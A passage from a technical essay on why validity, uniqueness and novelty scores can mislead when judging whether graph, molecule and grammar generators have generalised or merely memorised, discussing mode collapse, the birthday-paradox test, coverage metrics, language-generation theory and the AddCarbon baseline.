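Reporting the best checkpoint adds a bias on top of this noise. Suppose a model's true VUN stays at 0.9 and someone tests it at ten checkpoints, with a new batch of 40 graphs each time. The best of the ten scores will average 0.966 and will be 0.975 or higher 57% of the time. The bias also raises the baseline's score, so it does not necessarily favour the new method, but all the scores in the table are probably too high. Picking the best of several settings inflates the top score further. The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one batch and score it on another. For its SBM and planar graphs, *SPECTRE* chose checkpoints by graph statistics instead of VUN, which avoids most of the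 problem.

Only 85.9% of the real SBM training graphs pass the validity test, according to a figure from earlier work that Qin and colleagues include in their comparison. A perfect generator would therefore score about 0.86, so a rise from 0.900 to 0.975 does not mean that a model has moved closer to the true distribution.

*Fast Graph Generation via Autoregressive Noisy Filtration Modeling* (2025) argues for larger batches because small ones give imprecise estimates. It calculates that the standard error of validity can reach 7.9 percentage points with 40 graphs. With 1,024 graphs and a validity of 90%, the standard error would be just under 1 percentage point. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) provides larger SBM, planar and tree-like datasets, with thousands of graphs each for training and testing.

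The ranking of the settings is therefore weak evidence. I trust the fall in novelty and uniqueness more, because it does not depend on one batch at one checkpoint, and larger values of λ delayed it.

### Other kinds of graph

Position labels did much worse on planar graphs. Novelty and uniqueness began to fall near the point where validity peaked, so VUN stayed low or at zero for every value of λ that Honoré and colleagues tried. On trees, which are connected graphs without loops, both scores collapsed before the model had learned to make trees.

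Neither score collapsed on Erdős–Rényi graphs or on Barabási–Albert graphs, in which each new node links to six existing ones and favours those that already have many links. The labels did about as well as the baseline on both types of graph, but the baseline was already close to a perfect score, so there was little room for improvement.

Honoré and colleagues suggest that planar graphs and trees need labels based on structure, because a strict structural property defines them. The difficulty of the rule may matter as well. In their Erdős–Rényi graphs, each pair of nodes is joined independently with probability 0.6, so there is very little to learn. Wang, Finn and Liu found in experiments on artificial data that a harder rule takes longer to learn but barely changes the memorisation time. The period of good output before copying would then be shorter for harder rules, and might disappear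 if the rule is hard enough.

### How unique is the output of a pure copier?

A training-set resampler shows how far copying alone can lower uniqueness. Its expected uniqueness, *U*, takes a simpler form when the batch is much smaller or much larger than the training set:

$$U = \frac{n}{m}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{m}\right] \approx \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{m-1}{2n} & \text{if } m \ll n,\\[2mm] \dfrac{n}{m} & \text{if } m \gg n.\end{cases}$$

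| Training examples *n* | Samples *m* | Expected uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 40 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.63 |
| 128 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 million | 10,000 | 0.997 |

Novelty is zero in every row, but uniqueness reveals the copying only when the batch is not small compared with the training set. For graph benchmarks, a larger batch therefore both reduces the sampling error and makes it more likely that the same training graph is copied more than once.

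Partial copying is even harder to detect. If 20 graphs in a batch of 40 are random copies from a set of 128 and the other 20 are new and all different, uniqueness averages 0.96 and equals 1 in about one batch in five.

These figures are upper limits for a copier, because a model that favours some training examples repeats itself more often. They are lower under the stricter definition used by Honoré and colleagues, which counts only graphs that match no other generated graph. A resampler's draw has no match with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*m*−1</sup>, or 0.74 for 40 draws from 128 graphs. Uniqueness well below these values means the model has concentrated on a few outputs, whether or not they are copies.

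### Telling mode collapse from memorisation

High and low values of the two scores can combine in four ways:

| Novelty | Uniqueness | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Varied new output, good or bad | GraphRNN on planar graphs: 100% novel, 100% unique, 0% valid |
| High | Low | Mode collapse onto new samples | EDGE on trees: 100% novel, 7.5% unique |
| Low | High | Copying, with a batch much smaller than the training set | Resampler, 10,000 draws from 1.6 million: 0% novel, 99.7% unique |
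| Low | Low | Copying with a large batch, or collapse onto a few training examples | Resampler, 1,000 draws from 128: 0% novel, 13% unique |

The scores for the graph generators GraphRNN and EDGE come from Qin and colleagues' comparison. EDGE's batch of 40 contained only three different graphs, none of which was a tree.

Mode collapse can also produce valid objects. *SPECTRE* reports that 98.1% of the molecules generated by MolGAN, an adversarial model, were valid, but most were repeats, and only 10.2% were left after removing invalid molecules and duplicates. Most of those, 9.6% of the total, were not in the training set.

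*MolGAN* (2018) calls mode collapse a central limitation of its method and attributes it to training objectives that do not encourage variety. The model can also be trained with a reward for a chosen property, such as novelty. According to *Encoding Robust Representation for Graph Generation* (2018), rewarding novelty gave a perfect novelty score but made the collapse even worse. That makes sense if the model is rewarded each time it generates the same new molecule.

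Honoré and colleagues also distinguish a memorisation phase, in which novelty collapses, from an asymmetric phase, in which uniqueness collapses because the network has lost its permutation symmetry. A fall in uniqueness alone is therefore not evidence of copying.

Mode collapse doesn't always lower uniqueness. *SPECTRE* reports results for a MolGAN-style model trained on protein graphs, whose samples were 97.3% unique and 100% novel. Yet on average, two of its graphs differed in only 17.6% of their edges, compared with 78.8% for real proteins. The samples were nearly the same graph truncated to different sizes, so an exact comparison counted almost all of them as distinct.

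### The birthday-paradox test

Uniqueness is not much use for a generator with 100,000 possible outputs, because a batch of a few hundred will contain hardly any repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, showed that even a single repeat is informative. Among 23 people, the odds are better than even that two share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Similarly, if a generator has *N* equally likely outputs, a batch of *m* contains a duplicate with probability of about

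$$1-e^{-m^2/2N}.$$

If a generator has *N* equally likely outputs, a batch of *m* samples has a 50% chance of containing a duplicate when *m* is about 1.2√*N*. Arora and Zhang use the rougher rule that if batches of *m* samples often contain a duplicate, the generator has about *m*² different outputs.

For photographs, researchers look for near-duplicates. Software picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks whether any are duplicates. They then repeat the process with new batches.

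They tried this on GANs trained on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of faces. For DCGAN, a standard design, at least half of the batches of 400 faces contained a duplicate, which suggests that it could produce at most about 160,000 different faces. A program that only copied photographs at random from a set of 200,000 would need batches of about 530 to produce duplicates as often, so DCGAN's output was less varied than simple copying. Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. A batch of 400 with one duplicate would still have a uniqueness of 0.9975.

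Arora and Zhang tested each CIFAR-10 class separately. They could find duplicate cars or frogs in a batch of 50 samples, but needed 500 to find duplicate aeroplanes or ships. The closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so the cause was mode collapse and not copying.

An earlier theoretical result explains how this can happen. A discriminator of limited size can fail to distinguish a hugely varied distribution from one with relatively few outputs, and those outputs need not include any training images. The number of outputs that is enough for this to happen grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size. When Arora and Zhang gave DCGAN larger discriminators, the estimated number of different faces also grew roughly in proportion, before levelling off.

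The estimate goes wrong when some outputs are much more common than others, since, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out, the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling. If one image has a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 will contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, even if the generator can also make millions of others. What the duplicates really measure is an effective number of outputs,

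$$\frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2},$$

which is at most 100 in this example. Arora and Zhang reply that such a heavy concentration on a few images would itself be a failure of training.

The test also relies on a person's judgement of what counts as a duplicate. Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to variational autoencoders because the generated faces were too blurry to compare. *GAIT* (2019) automates the decision with a distance threshold, set so that real handwritten digits give an estimate of about ten. At that setting the test counts kinds of digit instead of individual images, so the estimate depends on the threshold.

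Duplicates alone cannot distinguish copying from mode collapse. A generator that draws equally from 100,000 memorised faces repeats itself as often as one that draws equally from 100,000 invented faces, so telling them apart requires comparing the duplicates with the training set.

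## Why can validity rise without generalisation?

Validity is a property of individual samples. Software checks a molecule's atoms and bonds without comparing the molecule to the training set. Training molecules pass this check, so copies of them pass too. If every real object is valid, a model that only resamples the training set and a perfect sampler from the true distribution both have a validity of 1. Most samples are invalid early in training, and validity rises whether the model replaces them with new valid objects or with copies.

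Software can also guarantee validity without any training. If a generator builds a molecule bond by bond and the program blocks any bond that would exceed an atom's valence, every finished molecule passes a valence check, even when the network's weights are random. A score of 100% on that check is therefore no evidence of learning. Other checks can still be informative, such as the connectivity test that most of NeVAE's molecules failed.

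### An experiment with a small grammar

It is hard to tell whether a model has learned the rules that make a molecule or photograph valid, because nobody can list every valid one. Favero and colleagues therefore trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar, the *random hierarchy model*, so that software could check the generated strings against every rule.

Each string starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, more rules replace each of those with a pair, and the last row is the finished string. Four numbers define the grammar:

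- *v* = 16 is the number of different symbols at each level.
- *m* = 4 is the number of rules for each symbol, all equally likely.
- *L* = 3 is the number of rounds of replacement.
- *s* = 2 is the number of symbols that replace each one.

Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, so one symbol becomes two, then four, then eight. The software chooses the rules at random once and keeps them fixed. Two different symbols never produce the same pair, so anyone who has the rules can work backwards from a finished string to its first symbol.

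There are 16 choices for the first symbol and four choices of rule for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 replacements, which makes

$$16 \times 4^7 = 262{,}144$$

valid strings. There are 16<sup>8</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of eight symbols, so only one in 16,384 is valid.

A model does not need to see all the valid strings to learn the rules. The number of examples it needs is roughly

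$$v\,m^{L+1} = 16 \times 4^4 = 4{,}096,$$

or 1.6% of the valid strings. This estimate compares the strength of the correlations that reveal the rules with the random noise in a finite sample.

Favero and colleagues trained networks of about 400 million parameters on 256 to 16,384 strings. At each checkpoint they generated 1,024 strings and counted how many broke a rule and how many were copied training strings. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, errors fell only when copying began. The models trained on 4,096 and 16,384 strings had error rates below 15% after about 4,096 steps, before they started to copy. Validity rose in both cases, but only the larger training sets led to new valid strings.

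Favero and colleagues also checked how often the model trained on 16,384 strings used each rule. When they stopped training at 32,768 steps, it used all the rules about equally often and almost independently of one another, as the grammar does. This is better evidence of generalisation than validity is, because a model's strings could all be valid even if it used only a few of the rules.

### Rules that a model satisfies only by copying

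A second grammar has five rounds of replacement and three rules per symbol. It generates about 10<sup>16</sup> valid strings, each 32 symbols long. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 1,024 of them.

The rules in the last round of replacement (level 1) each govern two neighbouring symbols in the finished string. Rules at higher levels govern longer stretches, and the first replacement (level 5) affects the whole string. Learning the rules at level ℓ takes roughly $v\,m^{\ell+1}$ examples:

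| Level | Symbols governed by one rule | Examples needed | Result with 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 144 | learned before copying |
| 2 | 4 | 432 | learned before copying |
| 3 | 8 | 1,296 | close to the limit |
| 4 | 16 | 3,888 | satisfied only by copying |
| 5 | 32 | 11,664 | satisfied only by copying |

This is *partial generalisation*. The model learned to produce short stretches that made sense, but it had too little data to learn how they fit together. Its whole strings became consistent only when it started to reproduce training strings.

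Two models trained on separate sets of strings made similar predictions until they began to copy their training data, as in Favero and colleagues' experiment with faces. Partial generalisation may also explain why some of the faces in that experiment were inconsistent.

Overall validity hides this progress, because a string that breaks a single high-level rule is as invalid as random symbols. Validity improves most when the model begins to copy, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest validity would mean choosing a model that copies. Scoring each level of rule separately would show the earlier learning, at least in domains where the rules can be divided into levels.

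### Counting valid samples that are new

A simple remedy is to measure validity only among new samples. Gili, Mauri and Perdomo-Ortiz (2023) based four measures on this idea in *Generalization Metrics for Practical Quantum Advantage in Generative Models*. They designed the measures with quantum computing in mind, but the measures work for any generator if software can check whether its outputs are valid.

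Suppose that there are |*S*| valid objects, that the training set contains *T* of them, and that the evaluator draws *Q* samples.

1. *Exploration*, *E*, is the fraction of the *Q* samples that are not in the training set, whether or not they are valid.
2. *Validity among unseen samples*, *F*, is the fraction of those new samples that are valid.
3. *Rate*, *R*, is the fraction of all *Q* samples that are both new and valid.
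4. *Coverage*, *C*, is the number of distinct new valid samples divided by |*S*| − *T*, the number of valid objects outside the training set.

The number of new samples is the numerator of *E* and the denominator of *F*, so it cancels when they are multiplied:

$$R = E \times F.$$

Ordinary validity, *V*, also counts the copies, which make up 1 − *E* of the samples. If the training examples are all valid,

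$$V = (1-E) + EF = 1 - E(1-F).$$

Validity can therefore rise because *F* rises or because *E* falls. In the second case, the model makes fewer new objects without getting better at making them.

In this example, 100 of the 1,000 valid objects are in the training set, and the model generates 200 samples at each of two checkpoints. At the first, 80 samples are copies of training objects and 120 are new. Of the new samples, 90 are valid, and they include 60 distinct objects. At the second, 180 samples are copies and 20 are new. Of the new samples, 15 are valid, and they include 12 distinct objects. The table compares these checkpoints with a pure copier and with a perfect sampler that draws all 1,000 objects with equal probability.

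| Model | *V* | *E* | *F* | *R* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.067 |
| Second checkpoint | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Training-set resampler | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect sampler (expected) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Validity rose from 0.85 to 0.975 between the checkpoints, although new samples were no more likely to be valid. The share of invalid samples fell to a sixth of its earlier value.

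Coverage matters because a useless model can score perfectly on the other three measures. Gili and colleagues trained generators to choose exactly 10 of 20 stocks, which allows 184,756 valid portfolios. One GAN had collapsed onto a single portfolio that was valid and not in the training set. It scored 1 for exploration, rate and validity among unseen samples, but its coverage was about 0.000005.

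Validity should also be compared with what chance would produce. A GAN that had not collapsed scored 0.263 for validity among unseen samples, while choosing stocks at random would score 0.17. A tensor network, a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics, scored 0.989. Its coverage was 0.409, or 97% of what Gili and colleagues expected from a perfect model with the same number of samples.

The measures need some care when training sets or batches differ in size:

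- **Rate** has a ceiling below 1 when the training set covers much of the domain. When the tensor network trained on half the valid portfolios, its rate was 0.497, which is almost the best possible.
- **Validity among unseen samples** also depends on the size of the training set. Gili, Hibat-Allah and colleagues (2023), in *Do Quantum Circuit Born Machines Generalize?*, studied 12-bit strings with exactly six ones, of which there are 924. With 30% of these in the training set, random strings score 0.17. With 90% in the training set, the same random strings would score only 0.03, because few valid strings are left to find.
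- **Coverage** stops being informative if the batch is too large. In the same study, 10,000 random strings reached 91% of the coverage expected from a perfect model, and the best trained circuit reached 92%.

Calculating coverage also requires the number of valid objects, which is usually unknown. For large domains, Gili, Mauri and Perdomo-Ortiz suggest dividing the number of distinct new valid samples by *Q* instead. This ratio equals VUN when VUN is defined as the fraction of samples that are valid, unique and novel.

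### Similar losses, different coverage

*"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization* (Raj, Mathur and Perdomo-Ortiz, 2026) used these measures to compare thirteen generators. Some were ordinary neural networks and others were quantum circuits, where each measurement produces a sample. One task was to generate 30-bit strings with exactly 15 ones. About 14% of all 30-bit strings obey this rule, and the training set contained 50,000 of these valid strings.

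The table shows five of the models. The second column gives the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far the statistics of the generated strings are from those of the data. Several of the quantum circuits train by reducing a loss of this kind.

| Model | Discrepancy (thousandths) | Validity among unseen samples |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small transformer | 1.00 | 0.70 |
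| Restricted Boltzmann machine (an older type of neural network) | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| Number-conserving quantum circuit | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| IQP quantum circuit | 1.43 | 0.14 |

The first four models had almost the same discrepancy, but the Boltzmann machine was hardly better than random bits at producing valid strings. The IQP circuit was no better than random. In a 16-bit version of the task, the circuit's loss fell during training while its coverage stayed at the level of random bits.

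The number-conserving circuit produced only valid strings because it cannot change how many ones a string contains, but it still had to learn to produce a wide range of them. In the 16-bit version, it reached a coverage of 0.40 with 10,000 samples. The best transformers reached 0.52, and a perfect sampler would reach 0.54.

Building a rule into a generator helps only if the real data follow it. The same restriction hurt performance on a set of human genetic variants encoded as 20-bit strings, because the number of ones ranged from 3 to 19 and the circuit could produce only one of these counts. Its coverage was 0.029, compared with 0.141 for the best model.

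Raj and colleagues also proved that a loss can be at its minimum even when coverage is tiny. Suppose the loss compares only *d* averages, such as how often each pair of bits agrees. We start with a distribution that gives every valid string the same probability. As long as more than *d* + 1 strings have positive probability, we can shift probability among them without changing the total or any of the averages. We do this until one string's probability reaches zero, then repeat with the rest until at most *d* + 1 strings remain. All of them are valid, and the loss is still at its minimum.

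One distribution over 12-bit strings with six ones matches every average involving one or two bits but uses only 66 of the 924 valid strings. A generator with this distribution would have perfect validity and a perfect loss, but it could never produce the other 93% of valid strings.

In the 16-bit task, Raj and colleagues could calculate each model's exact distance from the true distribution. Coverage ranked the models in nearly the same order as that distance, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and was a better guide than the discrepancy, which had a correlation of 0.79.

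### What theory can guarantee

These experiments leave open whether better algorithms could always combine validity with wide coverage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, introduced a game that makes part of this question precise. An adversary secretly chooses a language, here an infinite set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates given to the algorithm. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must output a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared. The algorithm wins if it eventually stops making mistakes.

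Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a winning algorithm exists for every countable list (one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This is surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the language is often impossible.

The algorithm can succeed without identifying the language. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every *n*, the set of integers from −*n* upwards. The adversary reveals 3, −2, 7 and −5. The language might start at −5 or lower, or it might contain every integer, and no finite number of examples can rule out the last possibility. An integer below −5 might not be in the language, but the algorithm can output a new positive integer every time and never be wrong.

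On harder lists, according to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), an algorithm that always picks the first candidate consistent with the examples can get stuck on a language that is too large. Every string the adversary reveals also belongs to the larger language, so no example ever rules it out. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes the natural remedy, which is to keep shrinking the set of strings under consideration until it fits inside the true language. The algorithm may then produce only a small part of that language.

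*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives an extreme case. If the true language is the positive integers, a generator can output a new power of 10 every time. Its validity, uniqueness and novelty are all perfect, but it can produce only seven of the first million integers.

Later work asked how much of the language a valid generator can cover. One measure is *lower density*, which is based on the fraction of the first *k* strings that the algorithm ever produces. As *k* grows, this fraction may keep fluctuating, and the lower density is the lowest level to which it keeps returning:

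$$\liminf_{k\to\infty} \frac{\text{number of the first } k \text{ strings produced}}{k}.$$

The original algorithm has a lower density of zero for some languages. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, report that a better algorithm can always reach 1/2, which is the best possible guarantee. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) explains that the adversary can reveal about half the strings before the algorithm outputs them, and those strings no longer count as new. The limit applies even if the algorithm is given the language, so it comes from the rules of the game and not from a conflict between validity and coverage.

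Validity and coverage do conflict when coverage has to be good everywhere. A set can have a high lower density and still have large gaps. For example, if we remove the *k* + 1 numbers from 2<sup>*k*</sup> to 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *k* from the positive integers for every *k* ≥ 0, only 210 of the first million are missing and the density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. If nearby strings have similar meanings, such a generator would miss whole topics or styles.

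*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement that the algorithm cover the language in good time, and finds that a low rate of mistakes can allow broad coverage when perfect validity would prevent it. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) identifies lists of languages for which a higher error rate does not improve coverage.

These are worst-case results about what an algorithm can guarantee after unlimited time, and they do not predict how a trained network will behave. But they show that a generator can have perfect validity and novelty with very poor coverage, and that for some problems no algorithm can avoid gaps in coverage.

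### When rising validity is good evidence

Validity is much more informative when novelty stays high and valid objects are rare. In the equation *V* = 1 − *E*(1 − *F*), validity nearly equals *F*, the share of new samples that are valid, when exploration (*E*) is near 1. A rise in validity must then come from a rise in *F*, because the share of copies has barely changed.

The grammar experiment meets both conditions. With 16,384 training strings, a random new string has about a one in 17,500 chance of being valid. The model's error rate fell below 15% before copying began. A perfect sampler would match a training string about 6% of the time. If the model did the same, at least 84% of its new strings were valid, which luck cannot explain. But 17% of random portfolios are valid, so a modest score on that task is weak evidence of generalisation.

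However, random strings are an easy standard to beat. Suppose a program copies a valid string and changes one symbol at random. The new string can be valid only if the changed pair matches one of the rules, which happens about a quarter of the time. If the new pair comes from a different symbol, the change must also pass the test at the next level. Averaged over random choices of rules, about 3% of the altered strings are still valid. That is more than 400 times the rate for random strings, although the program has learned nothing. The model's 84% is still far higher, so it must have learned some of the rules.

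A program that had learned only the level 1 rules could do much better. It could copy a training string and replace one or more pairs of symbols with other pairs that come from the same symbol one level up. The result would always be valid and usually new. Each string in the small grammar has four pairs with four versions each, which gives 256 variants. The program could therefore produce up to 65,536 valid strings, a quarter of all those in the grammar, from a training set of 256.

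## Does high novelty show that a model has generalised?

High novelty shows that a model rarely produces exact copies of its training data, but people often use novelty to judge generalisation as well. *Generating 3D molecules conditional on receptor binding sites with deep generative models* takes a novelty of 100% as a sign that its model did not simply memorise. *3CLpro inhibitors*, a search for drugs against a coronavirus enzyme, takes scores of 0.61 to 0.64 as a sign that its models may generalise poorly. The researchers then tried a more complex model with a novelty of 0.995, but dropped it because its molecules did badly on predicted binding to the enzyme.

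None of these scores means much unless we know what a perfect model would score.

### The novelty of a perfect model

A perfect model draws its samples from the true distribution *p*. If *T* is the set of training examples, each sample lands in *T* with probability *p*(*T*), so the expected novelty is

$$1 - p(T) = 1 - \sum_{x \in T} p(x).$$

The small grammar described earlier has 262,144 equally likely valid strings. If the training set contains 16,384 of them, *p*(*T*) is 1/16 and a perfect model has a novelty of 93.75%. I call this the *novelty ceiling*, although a bad model can exceed it.

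A model exceeds the ceiling by producing training examples less often than the true distribution does. Let *q*(*T*) be the probability that the model produces a training example. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \ge |p(T) - q(T)|,$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to any set of objects. A model of the grammar that never produces a training string has therefore put at least 6.25% of its probability in the wrong place. It may be generating invalid strings, or generating some new valid strings too often.

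Novelty exactly at the ceiling does not show that a model has generalised. A model that produced the same new string 93.75% of the time and copied training strings the rest of the time would also reach the ceiling.

Small batches make the comparison unreliable. A perfect model of the grammar would produce about 64 training strings in a batch of 1,024, so finding none would be a clear warning. In a batch of 40, the same model would produce none about 8% of the time.

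For most real data, nobody knows the ceiling on novelty. Brown and colleagues expect a good model to reproduce training molecules only rarely, because their training set is a tiny part of drug-like chemistry, which may include between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>60</sup> molecules. But the ceiling also depends on how probable each molecule is, and chemists make some kinds far more often than others. In *Language models can learn complex molecular distributions*, the same type of network had a novelty of 0.72 on one collection of molecules, 0.94 on another and 0.999 on a third, and these differences may reflect the data as much as the network.

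A held-out set can partly show whether a model has generalised. Suppose someone splits a dataset at random, with 80% for training and 10% for testing. A model that has learned the distribution without memorising should generate about eight training molecules for every test molecule. If it generates 80, it is biased towards the molecules it was trained on.

### The GuacaMol baselines

The ceiling explains why novelty can be too high. In the first results on the GuacaMol benchmark, from 2018, one program scored almost perfectly on validity, uniqueness and novelty, but its molecules looked nothing like the data.

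The last two columns of the table measure fit on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The property score compares simple chemical properties, such as molecular weight, between generated and training molecules. The ChemNet score is $e^{-0.2d}$, where *d* is the Fréchet ChemNet Distance. The last row is a later addition, explained below.

| Generator | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | Property score | ChemNet score |
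|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set resampler | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| LSTM (writes SMILES strings piece by piece) | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.529 |
| Graph search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |
| ORGAN (an adversarial model) | 0.379 | 0.841 | 0.687 | 0.267 | 0.000 |
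| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |

The graph search starts from a single molecule and refines it step by step. Ranking the generators by VUN would put the search ahead of every neural network in the table, but its ChemNet score of 0.015 corresponds to a distance of 21.0, compared with 0.46 for the LSTM.

Brown and colleagues also had several programs design molecules for particular goals, then passed the best ones through filters that catch unstable or reactive compounds. Only 22% of the graph search's molecules passed, compared with 77% of the LSTM's and 77% of the best molecules taken directly from the database. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the filters are crude, but the large gap suggests that much of the search's novelty comes from molecules chemists would not want.

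The LSTM has the best fit of the real generators and the second-lowest novelty, at 0.912. If the training molecules have a total probability of 8.8% under the true distribution, a model that matched that distribution perfectly would have the same novelty. If their total probability is almost zero, the LSTM has memorised some of them.

### AddCarbon

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues built a program that gets near-perfect scores on most of the measures in the table without learning any chemistry, and described it in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. Their program, AddCarbon, works in three steps:

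1. It picks a training molecule at random.
2. It inserts one carbon atom at a random place in the molecule's SMILES string.
3. It returns the result if the new molecule is valid and not in the training set, and otherwise tries again.

The SMILES string for ethanol, for example, is CCO. Adding a C at the start gives CCCO, which is propanol, and adding one at the end gives CCOC, which is an ether.

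The scores in the table come from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, an online summary of the paper. AddCarbon beats every real generator except the LSTM on the ChemNet score. It scores well because it adds only one carbon to each molecule. Molecules in this benchmark average about 28 non-hydrogen atoms, so the copies keep nearly all the structure of the originals.

Its perfect validity and novelty come from the third step, which discards any molecule that would fail either test. Any generator could use the same filter. The variational autoencoder that scored 0.69 for novelty on the MOSES benchmark would score 1.00 if someone deleted the molecules it had copied from the training set, even though the network would be unchanged. Filtering is sensible for a chemist who wants new molecules, but the novelty score after filtering is useless as evidence of learning.

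Renz and colleagues call the novelty test rather permissive, because changing a single atom of a training molecule is enough to pass it. Some versions are even more permissive. *Llamol*, a transformer for designing molecules, compares SMILES strings directly, so a training molecule written as a different string counts as new. Researchers have also mistaken known crystals for new ones.

*Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (2024) cites AddCarbon's scores to warn against treating higher novelty as better. The warning favours the paper's own model, which ranked seventh of nine on novelty, but it is correct.

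### A generator that picks atoms at random

Pölsterl and Wachinger tested a generator that, unlike AddCarbon, did not have the advantage of starting from real molecules. It chose atoms and bonds at random and checked only that no atom had too many bonds. They compared it with five trained models on QM9, a collection of small molecules.

The random generator had a uniqueness of 60.9%, the third highest of the six, and a higher novelty than two of the trained models. Its validity was low because many of its graphs were disconnected. Repeated sampling, described earlier, partly made up for this. Pölsterl and Wachinger concluded that one cannot clearly distinguish the random generator from the trained models using these three fractions.

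They then compared ten chemical properties of the generated molecules with those of real ones. For each property, they measured how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, and combined the results into a score where 1 is perfect. The random generator scored 0.350. NeVAE, a trained model that had scored only slightly better on the three fractions, scored 0.457. The randomly generated molecules were too heavy and too complex, among other faults.

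The same comparison explained the high novelty of another trained model, CGVAE. CGVAE tended to build molecules bigger than any in the data, so those molecules could not match a training molecule.

### The dispute over QM9

QM9 aims to list every molecule that meets certain constraints, including a limit of nine atoms other than hydrogen. Clément Vignac and Pascal Frossard argued that novelty is therefore a poor measure on this dataset. If the list is complete, any molecule outside it breaks one of the constraints, so high novelty could mean that a model has failed to learn the data. Later papers on diffusion models repeated the argument, and CGVAE's oversized molecules are an example of the problem.

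The argument applies to molecules that are missing from QM9. But novelty normally means absence from the *training set*, and researchers hold back part of QM9 for testing. If 80% of QM9 is used for training, all of a perfect sampler's new molecules would be in the held-out part, and its novelty would be 20%. A model with a novelty of 60% would produce training molecules half as often as it should. It would help to report how many samples match held-out molecules and how many match nothing in QM9.

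One could reply that such lists are never quite complete. Brown and colleagues describe a test on GDB-13, a much larger list of potentially stable molecules with up to 13 atoms other than hydrogen. Researchers trained a network on 0.1% of the list. With enough samples, it produced a large share of the rest, along with some molecules that the list had left out by mistake, so a generated molecule that is missing from the list is not always an error.

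The GDB-13 result is also some of the best evidence that a molecule generator can generalise, because so many of the model's new molecules were in GDB-13. Copying cannot explain this, since 99.9% of GDB-13 was not in the training set. Novelty alone would not have been enough to show generalisation, because the random generator's molecules were often new too.

The same approach would make novelty more useful on QM9. If the training set contained only 10% of the molecules, a perfect sampler would score 0.9, while a model that only copied its training data would score 0.

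Papers handle the problem differently. *E(n) Equivariant Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports novelty on QM9 among the valid molecules in a batch of 10,000. *A Simple and Scalable Representation for Graph Generation* (Jang, Lee and Ahn, 2023) omits novelty from its main comparison and uses six other measures. In that comparison, CGVAE's molecules were all valid, but their ChemNet distance was 1.852, about 20 times that of the paper's new model. *Beyond Flat Walks* does not use QM9 and reports novelty on five other molecular datasets.

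### The trade-off between novelty and fit

On many benchmarks, the models with the highest novelty fit the data worst. Four models from the MOSES results in *Score-Based Generative Models for Molecule Generation* follow this pattern exactly:

| Model | Novelty | ChemNet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Junction-tree autoencoder (assembles molecules from fragments) | 0.91 | 0.39 |
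| Hidden Markov model | 0.99 | 24.46 |
| Score-based model | 1.00 | 39.84 |

Novelty can fall as fit improves even if a model produces only copies and mistakes, because copies fit the data but are not new, and bad mistakes are usually new but do not fit. For example, a program could copy a training molecule with probability *c* and otherwise output a random one. Its novelty would be about 1 − *c*, and raising *c* would improve its fit, but it would not generalise at any value of *c*.

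Some generators let the user trade novelty for similarity to the training data. *De Novo Molecular Generation via Connection-aware Motif Mining* (2023) describes one that builds molecules from fragments found in the training data. The user decides how many times the software merges small fragments into larger ones, and more merging makes the output less novel and more similar to the training data. At the extreme, a fragment the size of a whole training molecule is a copy of that molecule.

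A higher novelty score is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another if its fit is worse. The evidence is stronger when a model improves on novelty or fit without getting worse on the other, but it is not conclusive, because AddCarbon does well on both.

### The effect of sampling temperature

Users can also change novelty without retraining the model. Most autoregressive generators have a *temperature* setting, τ, which changes the probability of each possible next token from *q* to

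$$q_\tau \propto q^{1/\tau}.$$

A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens even more, and a temperature above 1 makes unlikely ones more common.

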